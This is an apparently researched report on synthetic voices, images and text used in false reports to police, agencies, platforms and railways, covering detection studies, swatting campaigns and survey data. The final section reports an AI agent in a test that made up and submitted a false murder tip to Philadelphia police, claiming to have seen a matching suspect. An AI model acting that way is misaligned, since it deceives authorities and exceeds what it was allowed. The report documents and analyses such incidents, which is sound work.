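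Even the best detector in the table would raise many false alarms if synthetic callers were rare. If ten of 1,000 calls used synthetic voices, it would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 real callers.

Both phone results are probably optimistic for a call made today, because the test recordings come from collections first released in 2019 and 2021. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found that newer speech generators no longer leave the traces that detectors learned from older ones, and that conversational speech is consistently the hardest to protect. They advise against relying on detection alone for high-stakes decisions. A public benchmark run by the company Podonos now includes versions of its 4,524 clips degraded to sound like landline, mobile and internet calls. Nobody had yet published results on those versions, according to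 *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by a vendor competing in the benchmark.

Detectors can also mistake a real voice for a fake one after ordinary audio processing. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, tested one on genuine recordings cleaned up by speech-enhancement software, and the detector labelled 82% of them fake. Phones and calling apps routinely apply noise reduction, so an emergency centre that trusted such a detector could doubt genuine callers because of the phone or app they used.

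### Generated comments and letters

Text is the easiest kind of report to fake. The first large test took place in October 2019, when a program sent 1,001 generated comments to a US government consultation on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in 17 states. The model produced about 179,000 comments, and Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept the best half.

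The program took a little over four days to submit the comments. The website stopped accepting connections from Weiss's computer after about 900 comments, so the program switched to other addresses and sent the rest. The generated comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received. Weiss put the cost at under $100.

Weiss tested whether people could spot generated comments by recruiting 108 online workers who had first passed a test on obvious examples. They classified 49.6% of the comments correctly. They labelled 31% of the generated comments and 33% of the human ones as machine-written, so their labels were no help in identifying a comment's source. They mistook some human comments for generated ones because of typos, capital letters and, in a few cases, an "[Insert Comment Here]" left in a template.

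The judges were not agency staff, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Weiss had also removed the incoherent comments by hand, a step that current models make largely unnecessary.

US agencies have to consider relevant comments and respond to significant ones, so Weiss argued that a large volume of believable fakes could swamp them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) disagreed, arguing that existing safeguards and practices make ChatGPT unlikely to create new problems for rulemaking. The Center is partly right, because an agency isn't supposed to count comments like votes and can answer a thousand versions of one argument once. But someone has to read them to discover that they make the same argument. That was easier in 2017, when most of the 22 million comments on net neutrality (rules against internet providers favouring some websites) came from crude word substitution,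 which researchers could detect afterwards with text analysis.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner asked students to write letters arguing each side of six political issues, and had GPT-3 write more in the same style. They then emailed 32,398 of these letters to about 7,200 US state legislators, roughly five each, and counted the replies. Their Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports that reply rates for human and machine letters differed by 2% overall. The rates were equal on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's letters got a slightly higher rate, though the difference could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rates for GPT-3's letters were about 4% lower.

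A reply may not show that a letter deceived anyone, because an office may answer all its mail without checking who wrote it. The human letters were also fabricated, since students wrote them to order for both sides. The machine-written letters drew replies nearly as often as these did, with a tiny fraction of the effort.

Some of the generated letters did contain obvious errors, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner advise staff to look for details about the district, which the generated letters tended to lack. They also report that software could identify generated text with close to 90% accuracy, though at that rate it would wrongly flag many constituents' letters if most of the mail were genuine.

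They expect officials to put less weight on letters in future. In signal detection theory, this is a raised threshold, and it would harm real constituents. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Bryce Dietrich began a project in 2025, listed by the Social Science Research Council, on whether knowing that AI may have written a message changes how the public thinks about political participation.

### The same image under two rules

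Neither text experiment shows how an institution behaves when the law gives it a reason to act. Weiss withdrew the comments as soon as the consultation closed, and legislators are free to ignore their mail. An audit of X, formerly Twitter, comes much closer to showing this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 images of the same kind and varied the rule under which they reported them.

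The researchers first generated five nude images of nonexistent women and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure the images didn't resemble anyone real. They then set up ten new X accounts to be as alike as possible and posted all five images from each. At least ten days later, they began reporting the posts while posing as the women pictured. They reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's policy prohibits.

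The messages were nearly the same. The sender began one by claiming to own the copyright in the photo and the other by claiming to be the person in it, then said in both that they didn't consent to its being posted and wanted it removed immediately.

X removed all 25 images reported under copyright within 25 hours, the fastest after about 13. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity in the three weeks the researchers watched. It temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed each a copy of the complaint. The five accounts in the other group heard nothing, although X's policy is to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posts such images.

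The obvious explanation is the law. A site that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its safe harbour, and in 2024 a site that ignored a nudity complaint broke only its own rules. The two groups did differ in other ways, however:

- The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration. The nudity form required official identification instead.
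- The researchers had to lengthen the copyright message after X answered a shorter draft with a request for more information.
- They filed the copyright reports about a week after the others.

The week's delay can hardly have affected the gap, but the paperwork might have. If X's staff ignored nudity complaints that lacked convincing identification, part of the gap would be due to the form rather than the legal duty. However, X asked for more information about the short copyright draft and never did so for the nudity complaints.

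The effective sample may also be smaller than the number of images. X removed all the images of one woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that its staff handled them as a batch. If each batch counts as one decision, the audit contains ten decisions, five under each rule. Even then, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 252 times. The audit can't show whether other platforms behave like X, or whether X would treat a widely shared image the same way, since these posts averaged about eight views each.

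Li and colleagues studied how well the system serves victims and concluded that victims need a dedicated law. Their audit also tested how X handles false complaints, though they didn't set out to study this. All 50 complaints were false. The women didn't exist, the street addresses were random, and nobody owned a selfie taken by a real person. X nevertheless acted on all 25 copyright claims and punished the accounts they named. X asked for more information about the short draft to check whether the notice was complete, and a complete notice was enough.

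This would be stronger evidence about hoaxes if the uploaders had contested the reports. The images were nudes posted with pornographic hashtags from days-old accounts, so moderators had little reason to keep them up. Moderators might look more closely at a false claim against an established business or a journalist.

Copyright is also a poor tool for most real victims. Many don't own the copyright, since it normally belongs to whoever took the picture, and sending a copyright notice discloses the victim's name and address to the person who posted the picture. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues at length against relying on copyright.

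The main change since the audit is that platforms now have a legal duty to act on nudity complaints too, and must remove the images within 48 hours under a rule that took effect in May 2026. Platforms have had to build or adapt their reporting forms, and some make reporting easier than others. According to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Bluesky requires people to log in to report an image, while another platform said it would accept reports from logged-out users.

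If X's behaviour in 2024 was a response to legal risk, it should now remove the second group of images about as reliably as the first. It should also act on false requests about as reliably as on true ones, since the audit gives little sign that X could tell them apart. Qiwei Li, the lead researcher, makes a similar point in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), warning that mandatory fast removal "risks creating collateral damage". Li adds that victims still have to find, document and report the images, and start again whenever the images reappear on another site.

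### Harmless images that match a blacklist

Platforms look for known child sexual abuse images with perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed so that similar pictures get similar codes. They compare the code of each upload with a database of codes from known abuse images and flag any match. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) compares the three best-known systems: Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which more than 70 companies use; Meta's PDQ; and NeuralHash, which Apple released in 2021.

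People can evade these systems by altering an illegal picture until its code changes. Altering a picture to match the code of a completely different one matters more for false reports. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that this can be done to NeuralHash with only minor visible changes to the picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that Prokos and colleagues later forced matches in PhotoDNA and PDQ, and notes that one purpose of such attacks is to create false positives.

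A person who looks at the flagged picture will usually see at once that it's harmless, so the damage depends on whether anyone looks. If a provider's staff review every match, 10,000 forced matches at 30 seconds each would take one reviewer about two working weeks, and genuine matches would wait in the same queue. If the provider acts on matches automatically, a forced match becomes a weaponised report, since an innocent user could lose their account or have their name sent to the police.

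The experiments show little more than that forced matches are possible. The researchers worked on the algorithms, and none of these studies showed an altered picture to a provider's reviewers or recorded how a real platform handled one. An attacker would also need the code of an image in the database, and the organisations that keep these databases don't publish them.

### Beyond the laboratory

Call-takers work under conditions that the listening studies mostly leave out, some of which make fake voices harder to detect. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, and that people in real situations may be easier to fool. Stress might add to this, but the evidence is thin. Gohsen and colleagues had listeners press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1 in a stream of digits while they judged the voices. Accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%, a difference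 that could easily be due to chance. But only 11 of the 30 listeners found the double task harder, so the result is weak evidence about a call-taker who believes that someone is dying.

Bhatti and colleagues let their listeners replay each clip, which a call-taker can't do while the caller is still speaking. But the clips lasted 15 seconds at most and the listeners couldn't ask questions, whereas an emergency call can go on for minutes and the call-taker can ask for details, such as which door the gunman used.

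Knowing the place may help a call-taker spot a fake report more than listening closely to the voice. To test sound alone, Gohsen, Bhatti and their colleagues gave the real and synthetic voices identical words, which removed everything a call-taker could check, such as whether the street has a school on it or whether anyone else has called. Knowing the supposed caller may help less than one would hope. In a study that Gohsen and colleagues review, participants who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

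The largest omission from these studies is the duty to act despite doubt. Their listeners lose nothing by calling a voice fake, but a dispatcher who does so may leave people to die. Suppose a reported shooting is as likely to be real as false, every false caller uses a synthetic voice, and every genuine caller uses their own. If an average listener from the Barrington study calls the voice fake, the chance that the report is true falls from 50% to about 35%. If the SENTRY detector flags the voice, the chance falls to about 5%. Both are far above the chance of about one in a thousand that is enough to justify responding to a reported shooting. Even a warning from the best detector in the table would therefore not justify staying away, although it could affect how officers behave when they arrive.

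## Case reports and a survey: swatting and hoax emergency calls

Police usually go to a reported shooting even when they suspect a hoax. In Paso Robles, California, police received a single call about a gunman at a vineyard resort. According to the Paso Robles Daily News' *Paso Robles Police respond to active shooter hoax call* (2026), the number appeared to come from New Mexico and the details didn't seem legitimate, but officers went there immediately. Hoaxers took advantage of this for decades without AI, so working out what synthetic voices have added takes some care.

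### How a call becomes an armed response

Many hoaxers call a school office, a hospital or a non-emergency police number instead of 911, and whoever answers passes the threat on. In March 2026, a nurse at the Central Montana Medical Center took a call from a man who said he was holding his wife and children hostage. Staff told police that the caller was suspicious and kept him on the line to learn more, according to KBZK's *'Swatting' hoax targets Fergus and Gallatin counties* (2026). A frightened school secretary might not mention any suspicion, and police would then receive the false report from someone acting in good faith.

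The call-taker's classification decides most of what happens next, because a shooting in progress gets the highest priority. The call-taker can suspect a hoax from the FBI's warning signs, such as contradictory answers or the lack of any other calls. David Riedman notes in *What is swatting and is it getting worse?* that the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan brought more than 100 calls in the first minute. But a real attack also starts with one call, so waiting for a second would delay the response.

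The dispatcher then sends officers. According to Riedman, who created a database of US school shootings, a reported school shooting can bring every officer in the area, including those off duty, at speeds of up to 100 miles an hour. The people inside the school often know nothing about the threat. While officers are on their way, someone can phone the building to check, and the first officer to arrive can look around and call off the rest. Police disagree about how far to trust such checks. The checks also help less with bomb threats, since a quiet building may still contain a bomb. Officers generally search the building, and its managers have to decide whether to send everyone home.

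After threatening calls to schools in Placer County, California, the sheriff and the schools superintendent announced that threats "will always be treated as real", in a statement published in the Placer Sentinel's *Threats to Schools Are Taken Seriously* (2026). James Turgal, a former FBI official, told Good Morning America that local officers still run to the school even when a dispatcher has doubts.

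Base rates support sending someone. US schools received more than 850 verified hoax calls in the 2023–24 school year, according to the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group backed by the equipment maker Motorola Solutions. If five schools had a real attack that year, and each event is counted once, about one report in 170 would be true, nearly six times the one-in-a-thousand threshold in the earlier example. This calculation does not show how many officers should go or whether they should arrive with guns drawn.

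### Deaths, sellers and sentences

According to Riedman, people have made false emergency calls to bring police to a building since the 1970s. Swatting became widely known around 2015, when hoaxers sent police to the homes of people livestreaming video games.

The best-known death, in Wichita, Kansas, in December 2017, also began with a game. Two players had quarrelled over a small bet, and one asked Tyler Barriss, who lived in Los Angeles, to send police to the other's address, which was out of date. Barriss told police that he had shot his father and was holding relatives hostage there. Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who had no part in the quarrel, came to the door, and an officer across the street shot and killed him. In 2019 a federal judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison.

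Barriss used his own voice, and the call was lethal because his story gave officers reason to see an ordinary movement in a doorway as a threat. A hoax can also kill without anyone firing a shot. Mark Herring, a 60-year-old grandfather, had a fatal heart attack when teenagers swatted him over his Twitter handle, according to TechSpot's *A Telegram channel may be offering swatting-as-a-service*.

From 2021, the better-documented campaigns targeted schools. According to Education Week (2023), police arrested a 20-year-old from Charlotte, North Carolina, accused of making a series of hoax calls to schools in the first half of 2021. In the autumn of 2022, 182 schools in 28 states received false threats within 38 days. Riedman describes February and March 2023 as the worst period, when hoaxers could target a dozen or more schools in one state in a day.

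Nobody in these school campaigns died as Finch did, but the police responses were dangerous. Riedman reports that officers in Massachusetts and Colorado accidentally fired their guns inside occupied schools while searching for gunmen who didn't exist. Police in Michigan drove a car through a school's locked front door. In Florida, an officer responding to a false report the day after the 2018 Parkland shooting shot himself in the leg inside a school.

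Vice traced dozens of hoax calls to Torswats, an account on the messaging app Telegram that offered such calls for money and used a computer-generated voice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* lists high schools, private homes, streamers, businesses and police departments among the reported targets. Some calls led to lockdowns or an armed response.

Torswats was Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. Filion admitted making more than 375 hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, and in February 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Another serial caller, Garcia, from Bremerton, Washington, received three years, according to the Justice Department. Garcia made his calls over the internet between June 2022 and March 2023 and urged people on social media to watch.

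Sentences therefore seem to depend much more on whether someone gets hurt than on how many calls the hoaxer makes. Federal law likewise caps the sentence at five years unless someone is seriously hurt. State law can be harsher on a call that injures nobody. In Michigan, communicating a threat of terrorism is a 20-year felony and calling in a bomb threat is a four-year felony, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Reminds Residents of Potential Punishments for Swatting* (2026).

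Arrests can still help a lot if a few people make most of the calls. Riedman, writing after a wave of university hoaxes in August 2025, thought the problem in primary and secondary schools had "mostly faded" after police caught several serial callers, one of whom had made hundreds of calls. A few hoaxes a week continued.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Hoax callers targeted the universities as their academic year began. Riedman names nine universities, from Villanova in Pennsylvania to Northern Arizona, where someone called 911 to report a shooting that wasn't happening. The Public Safety Threat Alliance counts ten and blames Purgatory, an online group that organises swatting. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had judged the group "very likely" responsible. Federal prosecutors had charged three alleged members of Purgatory in 2024 over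 earlier hoaxes, so if the analysts are right, those charges didn't stop the group.

Hoaxers continued in 2026 and targeted a wider range of places. In February, the University of Wisconsin–Parkside was among several campuses that evacuated after threats. That spring, hoax calls led zoos around the country to evacuate or close. Police in Warren, Michigan, reported a surge of false calls in March that strained the department, according to *Recent String of Swatting Calls Creates 'a Severe Threat to Public Safety'* (2026). In late April, bomb threats locked down several high schools in California's Central Valley. *Multiple Valley high schools locked down after hoax bomb threats* (Colón, 2026) reports that Reedley High School stayed locked down for close to an hour while police searched it.

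On one day in October, four Wisconsin school districts reported threats or related disruption, and some evacuated buildings and changed their homecoming events, according to IBTimes UK's *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (2026). Authorities classified the incidents in two of the districts as swatting and involved the FBI. Waves like this make Riedman's judgement that school hoaxes had mostly faded seem out of date, though nobody has published a 2026 count that would settle the question.

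The usual harm in these campaigns was lost time and fear. During a hoax in Yuba County, California, in January, teachers told their classes that the lockdown was not a drill, according to CBS News' *Yuba County school lockdown leaves parents frustrated over information from officials*. One eighth-grader assumed they were saying it to keep everyone quiet. Officials often warn that hoaxes also delay help for people in real emergencies. This is likely, because hoaxes occupy dispatchers and responders who would otherwise be available, but the published accounts of these campaigns include no measured delays.

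### The synthetic-voice calls of 2026

Several of the 2026 threats were reportedly machine-generated. In January, at least 11 schools in Colorado received what was probably the same bomb threat by phone and email. State investigators looked into a possible link to AI-generated calls, according to *Colorado Division of Homeland Security investigates school threats* (2026), a bulletin from MCAC, Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre. The threats were baseless, but several schools brought in bomb-detection teams or started late.

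The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that in March a caller with an AI-generated voice told a police dispatch centre that a bomb would go off unless someone paid $10,000. It says the caller refused to give any personal information and the number was untraceable. Burbank High School in southern California received a similar threat on April 1 from a caller who claimed to have planted explosives and demanded money. According to the Burbank Police Department's *False Bomb Threat at Burbank High School* (2026), police thought this caller was using a voice-modulating device. Such devices alter a live human voice and need not involve AI. Nobody has linked the two calls, and the two kinds of voice could be hard to tell apart over a phone line.

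In a voicemail left overnight for Cody High School in Wyoming, a speaker with a robotic voice claimed to have planted bombs and threatened to shoot every student if anyone moved them. The superintendent received it at 7:05 a.m. and called the police, who searched the building and declared the threat a hoax, according to the News Letter Journal's *Cody High School receives bomb threat*. The caller didn't need to sound like a frightened witness, because a bomb threat triggers a search whoever makes it.

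The most detailed account of any of these cases comes from Wheatland Union High School, also in Yuba County, because its superintendent, Nicole Newman, wrote to families as events unfolded. On Tuesday, August 18, the district kept students away while police searched the campus with dog teams, some from a nearby Air Force base. Staff took students who had already arrived to a church gym. Police found nothing, but the search took so long that the district cancelled classes so parents could plan the rest of their day. On Wednesday there was a threat to the high school and to Bear River, a nearby middle school, and the district again told families to keep their children at home.

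A third call came overnight, this time naming only "schools in Wheatland". By then the district had posted guards through the night and checked its camera footage, which showed no intruders. Police swept the campuses again and judged the call not credible, and every school opened on its normal schedule. The caller's voice seems to have had little to do with that decision. The district could open because it had evidence about its buildings that didn't depend on the call, although the guards and the sweep still cost money.

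Newman's messages never mention AI. That label comes from the headline of CBS News' *AI-generated bomb threat at Yuba County schools disrupts classes* (2026), which refers to the second day. In most of these cases the evidence for AI seems to be that the voice sounded artificial, which an ordinary text-to-speech program could also explain. The same uncertainty also applies to the earlier Torswats calls. The voice in those calls answered operators' questions in close to real time, but TechSpot couldn't establish whether generative AI had produced it, and according to the AI Incident Database, nobody has identified the tool.

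### What emergency centres reported

Individual cases can't show how common these calls are. The best evidence on that is a survey that the Public Safety Threat Alliance ran with APCO International, an association of people who work in emergency communications. The survey was open from December 4, 2025 to January 30, 2026, and 766 people responded.

| Answer | Responses | Share of 766 |
|---|---|---|
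| No swatting incident in the past year | 65 | 8% |
| 1 to 5 incidents | 473 | 62% |
| 6 to 10 incidents | 100 | 13% |
| More than 10 incidents | 68 | 9% |
| Unable to count | 60 | 8% |
| Named false caller ID as a barrier to checking calls | 549 | 72% |
| Named internet calling as a difficulty | 466 | 61% |
| Reported AI-generated voices | 262 | 34% |
| Report incidents to local investigators | 598 | 78% |
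| Notify the FBI | 152 | 20% |
| Notify state homeland security | 99 | 13% |
| No central body tracks their swatting data | 277 | 36% |
| Want a national threat database | 445 | 58% |

Of the respondents, 641 (84%) had dealt with at least one incident. This share can't be generalised to all American emergency centres, because centres that had just handled a hoax had more reason to answer. The organisers sent the survey to APCO members and industry contacts, and Motorola Solutions' *Evolution of swatting* invited every agency to take part. The United States has more than 5,000 emergency centres, so if every centre with an incident had replied, the true share would be below 13%. It is probably well above that, but the survey can't be used to estimate how far.

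It's also unclear whether the 766 responses represent centres or individuals. The Public Safety Threat Alliance treats them as centres, whereas APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* (2026) describes them as 766 "public safety communications professionals". If two people at one centre answered, its incidents were counted twice. The survey could also have missed many incidents, because 60 respondents couldn't count theirs and centres lack a shared definition of swatting. Some log hoaxes under headings such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines". Motorola Solutions sells equipment to emergency centres, so it has a commercial interest in their worrying about swatting.

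The figure for AI voices is the least reliable. Nobody checked the recordings. Respondents noticed a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing, which can also come from a voice changer, a text-to-speech program or a nervous person reading a script. The alliance discusses AI voices together with recorded audio, so some of the 262 may have heard recorded audio instead.

Mistakes add up when a survey question covers a whole year. Listeners in the Barrington experiment judged about a third of real voices to be fake. If call-takers did the same, a centre that received three hoax calls in a year, all from people using their own voices, would have about a 70% chance of reporting at least one AI voice. Call-takers probably make this mistake less often, since they hear longer speech and aren't told to expect fakes. The count would also miss any synthetic voice good enough to pass as human. The 262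 responses are best read as the number of respondents who heard something that sounded artificial.

Press accounts have put the AI share at about 14%, but 262 is 34% of 766. APCO's one-page appendix, *Cybersecurity and Cyber Physical Implications of Swatting*, contains no survey figures that explain the difference. If respondents could select several technologies, 14% may be the AI share of all selections. That would require about 1,870 selections in total, and the three answers in the table that concern callers' technology already account for 1,277.

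The 262 may instead be incidents, as the alliance's wording partly suggests. If each response came from a separate centre, respondents handled at least 473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11 = 1,821 incidents, and 262 is about 14% of that. The match with the reported 14% may be a coincidence. It is safer to quote the count of 262 without the percentage.

Respondents from centres that train staff on swatting reported more confidence in handling suspicious calls. The survey didn't test whether they were also more accurate.

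### How many hoaxes, and what they cost

Earlier counts of hoaxes are hard to compare with the survey or with each other, because some are of calls and others of places.

| What the source counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with false threats, 28 states | 182 | 38 days in autumn 2022 | TechSpot, citing NPR |
| New York schools affected by 36 false reports | Nearly 230 | 2023 | Fox News |
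| Colleges and high schools with bomb or shooting hoaxes | More than 250 colleges and 100 high schools | One year, ending about 2023 | UW Police Department |
| Verified hoax calls about schools | More than 850 | 2023–24 school year | Public Safety Threat Alliance |
| Incidents aimed at members of Congress | More than 50 | 2024 election cycle | Public Safety Threat Alliance |
| Survey respondents with at least one incident | 641 of 766 | Roughly 2025 | Public Safety Threat Alliance |

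The New York figures, from Fox News, average more than six schools per report, so a count of affected schools could be several times a count of calls for the same campaign. The University of Washington Police Department says some of the calls in its count were computer generated, so hoax callers were already using artificial voices in about 2023.

The survey's minimum of 1,821 incidents is about twice the school total for 2023–24. The survey also covers homes, businesses, hospitals and officials, and homes were the most frequent target, so the difference isn't evidence that swatting doubled. It does suggest that counting only schools misses a large part of the problem.

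The FBI gave no totals in either of its public notices, *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* (2025) and the 2026 update. A federal count would help, but it would be incomplete if it relied on emergency centres to notify the FBI, since only one in five survey respondents does so. Someone who hoaxes five neighbouring counties in a day may look like five unrelated callers.

Riedman roughly estimates that the police response to school hoaxes in 2023 cost at least $82.3 million. He thinks the total would reach hundreds of millions with lost class time, parents' missed work, damage and injuries included. If 2023 had about as many calls as the 850 in the 2023–24 school year, the police response would have cost nearly $100,000 a call.

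The Public Safety Threat Alliance gives an average price of $50 to $75 for a hoax from a paid swatter. If that price is the sender's cost, the cost ratio is between 1,300 and 1,900. Both the price and the response cost are shaky estimates, and $100,000 seems high for a call that one patrol car could settle. But even if the average response cost only $1,000, the public would still spend at least 13 times as much as the hoaxer.

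### What AI has added to internet calling

Internet calling already gave hoaxers most of what they needed before voice generation became good. They could call from anywhere, hide or falsify their numbers, and ring many places in a day. Garcia and many others used it, and far more survey respondents named false caller ID or internet calling than AI voices. Turgal told Fox News that advances in AI had helped drive the increase in swatting because the technology makes callers harder to trace, but that reason fits internet calling better. Neither of the FBI's notices mentions synthetic voices.

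A synthetic voice hides things that a phone number doesn't, such as the caller's age and accent. Good Morning America quotes a police radio message about a hoax at Valparaiso University in Indiana, in which the caller "sounded like he was trying to change his accent". A teenager using a generated adult voice wouldn't have to disguise their own. Synthetic voices could also make prosecution harder. Education Week reports that police in Ohio arrested an 11-year-old girl over a hoax call to a middle school, though her mother insisted that the voice on the recording wasn't her daughter's. Nothing suggests that the Ohio call involved AI, but a defence like the mother's is harder to dismiss now that AI can copy voices.

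There is little sign that AI voices have brought a larger police response. KTVU's *Lafayette police investigate possible 'swatting' following school threats* reports that Acalanes High School in Lafayette, California, locked down for more than an hour in August 2026 after an anonymous call, but doesn't mention AI. Cody and Burbank responded much as schools do to any bomb threat. When police respond to nearly every report of this kind, a more convincing voice adds little. Realism would matter more if agencies began to screen calls strictly.

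The cases also do not show that AI has made campaigns larger. Hoaxers in 2022 and 2023 reached hundreds of schools, and Filion made more than 375 calls. An automated caller that could hold many conversations at once would not be limited by one person's time, but none of the 2026 campaigns is known to have worked that way. Police have feared for years that hoaxers could also use fabricated video. As emergency centres prepared to accept pictures and video, Chuck Wexler of the Police Executive Research Forum told Connecticut Public (2018) that someone could send a centre a video that "appears to be one thing when in fact it is something quite different".

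The clearest change may be in calls from people who believe the emergency is real. In Lawrence, Kansas, in November 2025, a woman received a call from her mother's number. The caller said that someone was threatening her mother with a gun, and a voice in the background sounded like her mother's. The woman called 911. Officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and pulled over a car before learning that the call was a scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025). In July 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a similar call that imitated a daughter's voice and demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in another city, unaware of the call, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615* (2026).

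Both 911 callers believed what they reported, so neither call was a false report in the usual sense. The scammers wanted money, and the police response was a side effect. Kidnapping scams like these predate voice cloning, and a scream in the background used to convince some victims, so AI may not have been essential in either case. But a familiar voice should convince more people, and a convinced caller doesn't show the usual signs of a hoax. The caller is local, frightened and willing to give a name and answer questions, so keeping them on the line won't expose the lie. Police have to find the supposed victim, and in Lawrence that meant stopping a car they had reason to think held an armed kidnapper.

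## Case reports: AI images, audio and agents that set off official action

The woman who called 911 in Lawrence made an honest report because a voice on the phone had fooled her. Fake pictures and recordings also often reach institutions without their makers reporting them. Someone who believes the fake contacts the police or a railway, or officials come across it online.

Some people make synthetic content out of malice, to get an institution to harm someone. Pranksters want a reaction from a friend or the public and may not expect an official response. Other reports are sent by accident, which has become possible because AI agents can fill in and submit forms without anyone watching. An institution usually can't tell these cases apart when it has to act, but the difference matters for punishment and prevention.

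### Malice: the Pikesville recording

In January 2024, a recording spread online that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, insulting Black students and Jewish families. The school system put Eiswert on leave and opened an investigation. The school received many angry calls, and police guarded Eiswert's home. No law set a deadline for these responses, but a school system can hardly ignore a recording that sounds like its principal insulting students.

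In April, Baltimore County police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They said Darien had made the recording with AI tools in retaliation for Eiswert's inquiry into Darien's use of school money. Forensic analysts had found signs of AI generation, and detectives had linked Darien to the email account that first sent out the recording. In 2025 Darien took an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, conceding, without admitting guilt, that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict, and was sentenced to four months in jail.

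It took about three months to clear Eiswert publicly. A recording of a private conversation gives investigators no physical scene to inspect, and Eiswert's denial could not settle the matter because a guilty principal would also have denied it.

### Pranks that reached the police

In the autumn of 2025, teenagers used AI image tools to add a dishevelled stranger to photos of their own homes and sent the pictures to their parents as if the man had just walked in. Some parents called the police. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that officers treat such a call as a burglary in progress because they don't know it's a prank. A sheriff's office in Ohio charged juveniles over similar incidents.

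These pictures only had to fool a parent, who then sincerely reported an intruder to the call-taker. The deception rarely lasts long, since the child can confess and officers will find no stranger. Before then, the main danger is that armed officers searching the house may mistake a relative for the intruder.

AI-made pictures of animals have misled officials in Asia. In October 2025, police in Lucknow, India, arrested a young man over a picture of a leopard that had alarmed residents and sent forest staff looking for it. In April 2026, a wolf escaped from a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea, and an AI-made picture of it at a road junction led the authorities to move their search there. Police arrested a man who said he had done it for fun. The search was already under way, so the picture wasted searchers' time rather than setting off a new deployment.

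Sometimes the only response is a public statement. According to gen-ai.news' *Photos of ‘Cat in the Hat Serial Killer’ Are AI-Generated, Police Say* (2026), police forces in Britain and Ireland had to reassure people in August 2026 that a murderer dressed like the Dr. Seuss character didn't exist. In one statement, police told the public that the "Cat in the Hat was not in your driveway". Such a statement takes little effort and may save the police from answering many worried calls.

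### The Lancaster bridge

In December 2025, soon after a small earthquake, a picture appeared on social media that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail, which runs Britain's track, learned of the picture at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge until inspectors could check it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight trains. Nobody has publicly identified who made the picture.

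Network Rail was right to stop the trains, just as police are right to answer a doubtful report of a shooting. The earthquake made real damage more likely than on an ordinary night, and it also made the fake more believable, whether or not its maker planned this.

The Lancaster fake lasted 90 minutes and the Pikesville fake lasted three months, mostly because someone could go and look at the bridge in Lancaster. How realistic the fakes were probably mattered less.

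### The accidental homicide tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented accident began with a routine test. Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On July 18, 2026, one of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. the model filled in and submitted the tip form.

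An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder that began, "I may have information regarding this case." According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model then claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the case page, and asked police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty and that the page had no description to match. A detective could have concluded from the mention of a description that the tip was invented, but one with an unpublished description on file might have thought the writer knew something.

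Police have no fixed deadline for a tip about an old murder, so this trigger was much weaker than a 911 call. Someone only had to read the tip and decide whether to follow it up. That didn't happen because the tip ended up as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials didn't tell ABC News why.

The accounts differ on what was marked as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, says police later found the submission marked as spam in the website's tip records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the tip entered police records and its notification email went to spam. If an ordinary email filter caught the notification, that may have been luck, and the filter could catch genuine tips too. If the website marks tips as spam because the contact fields are blank, it also loses tips from witnesses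 who are afraid to give their names. Either way, the spam marking isn't good evidence that the department can recognise machine-written tips.

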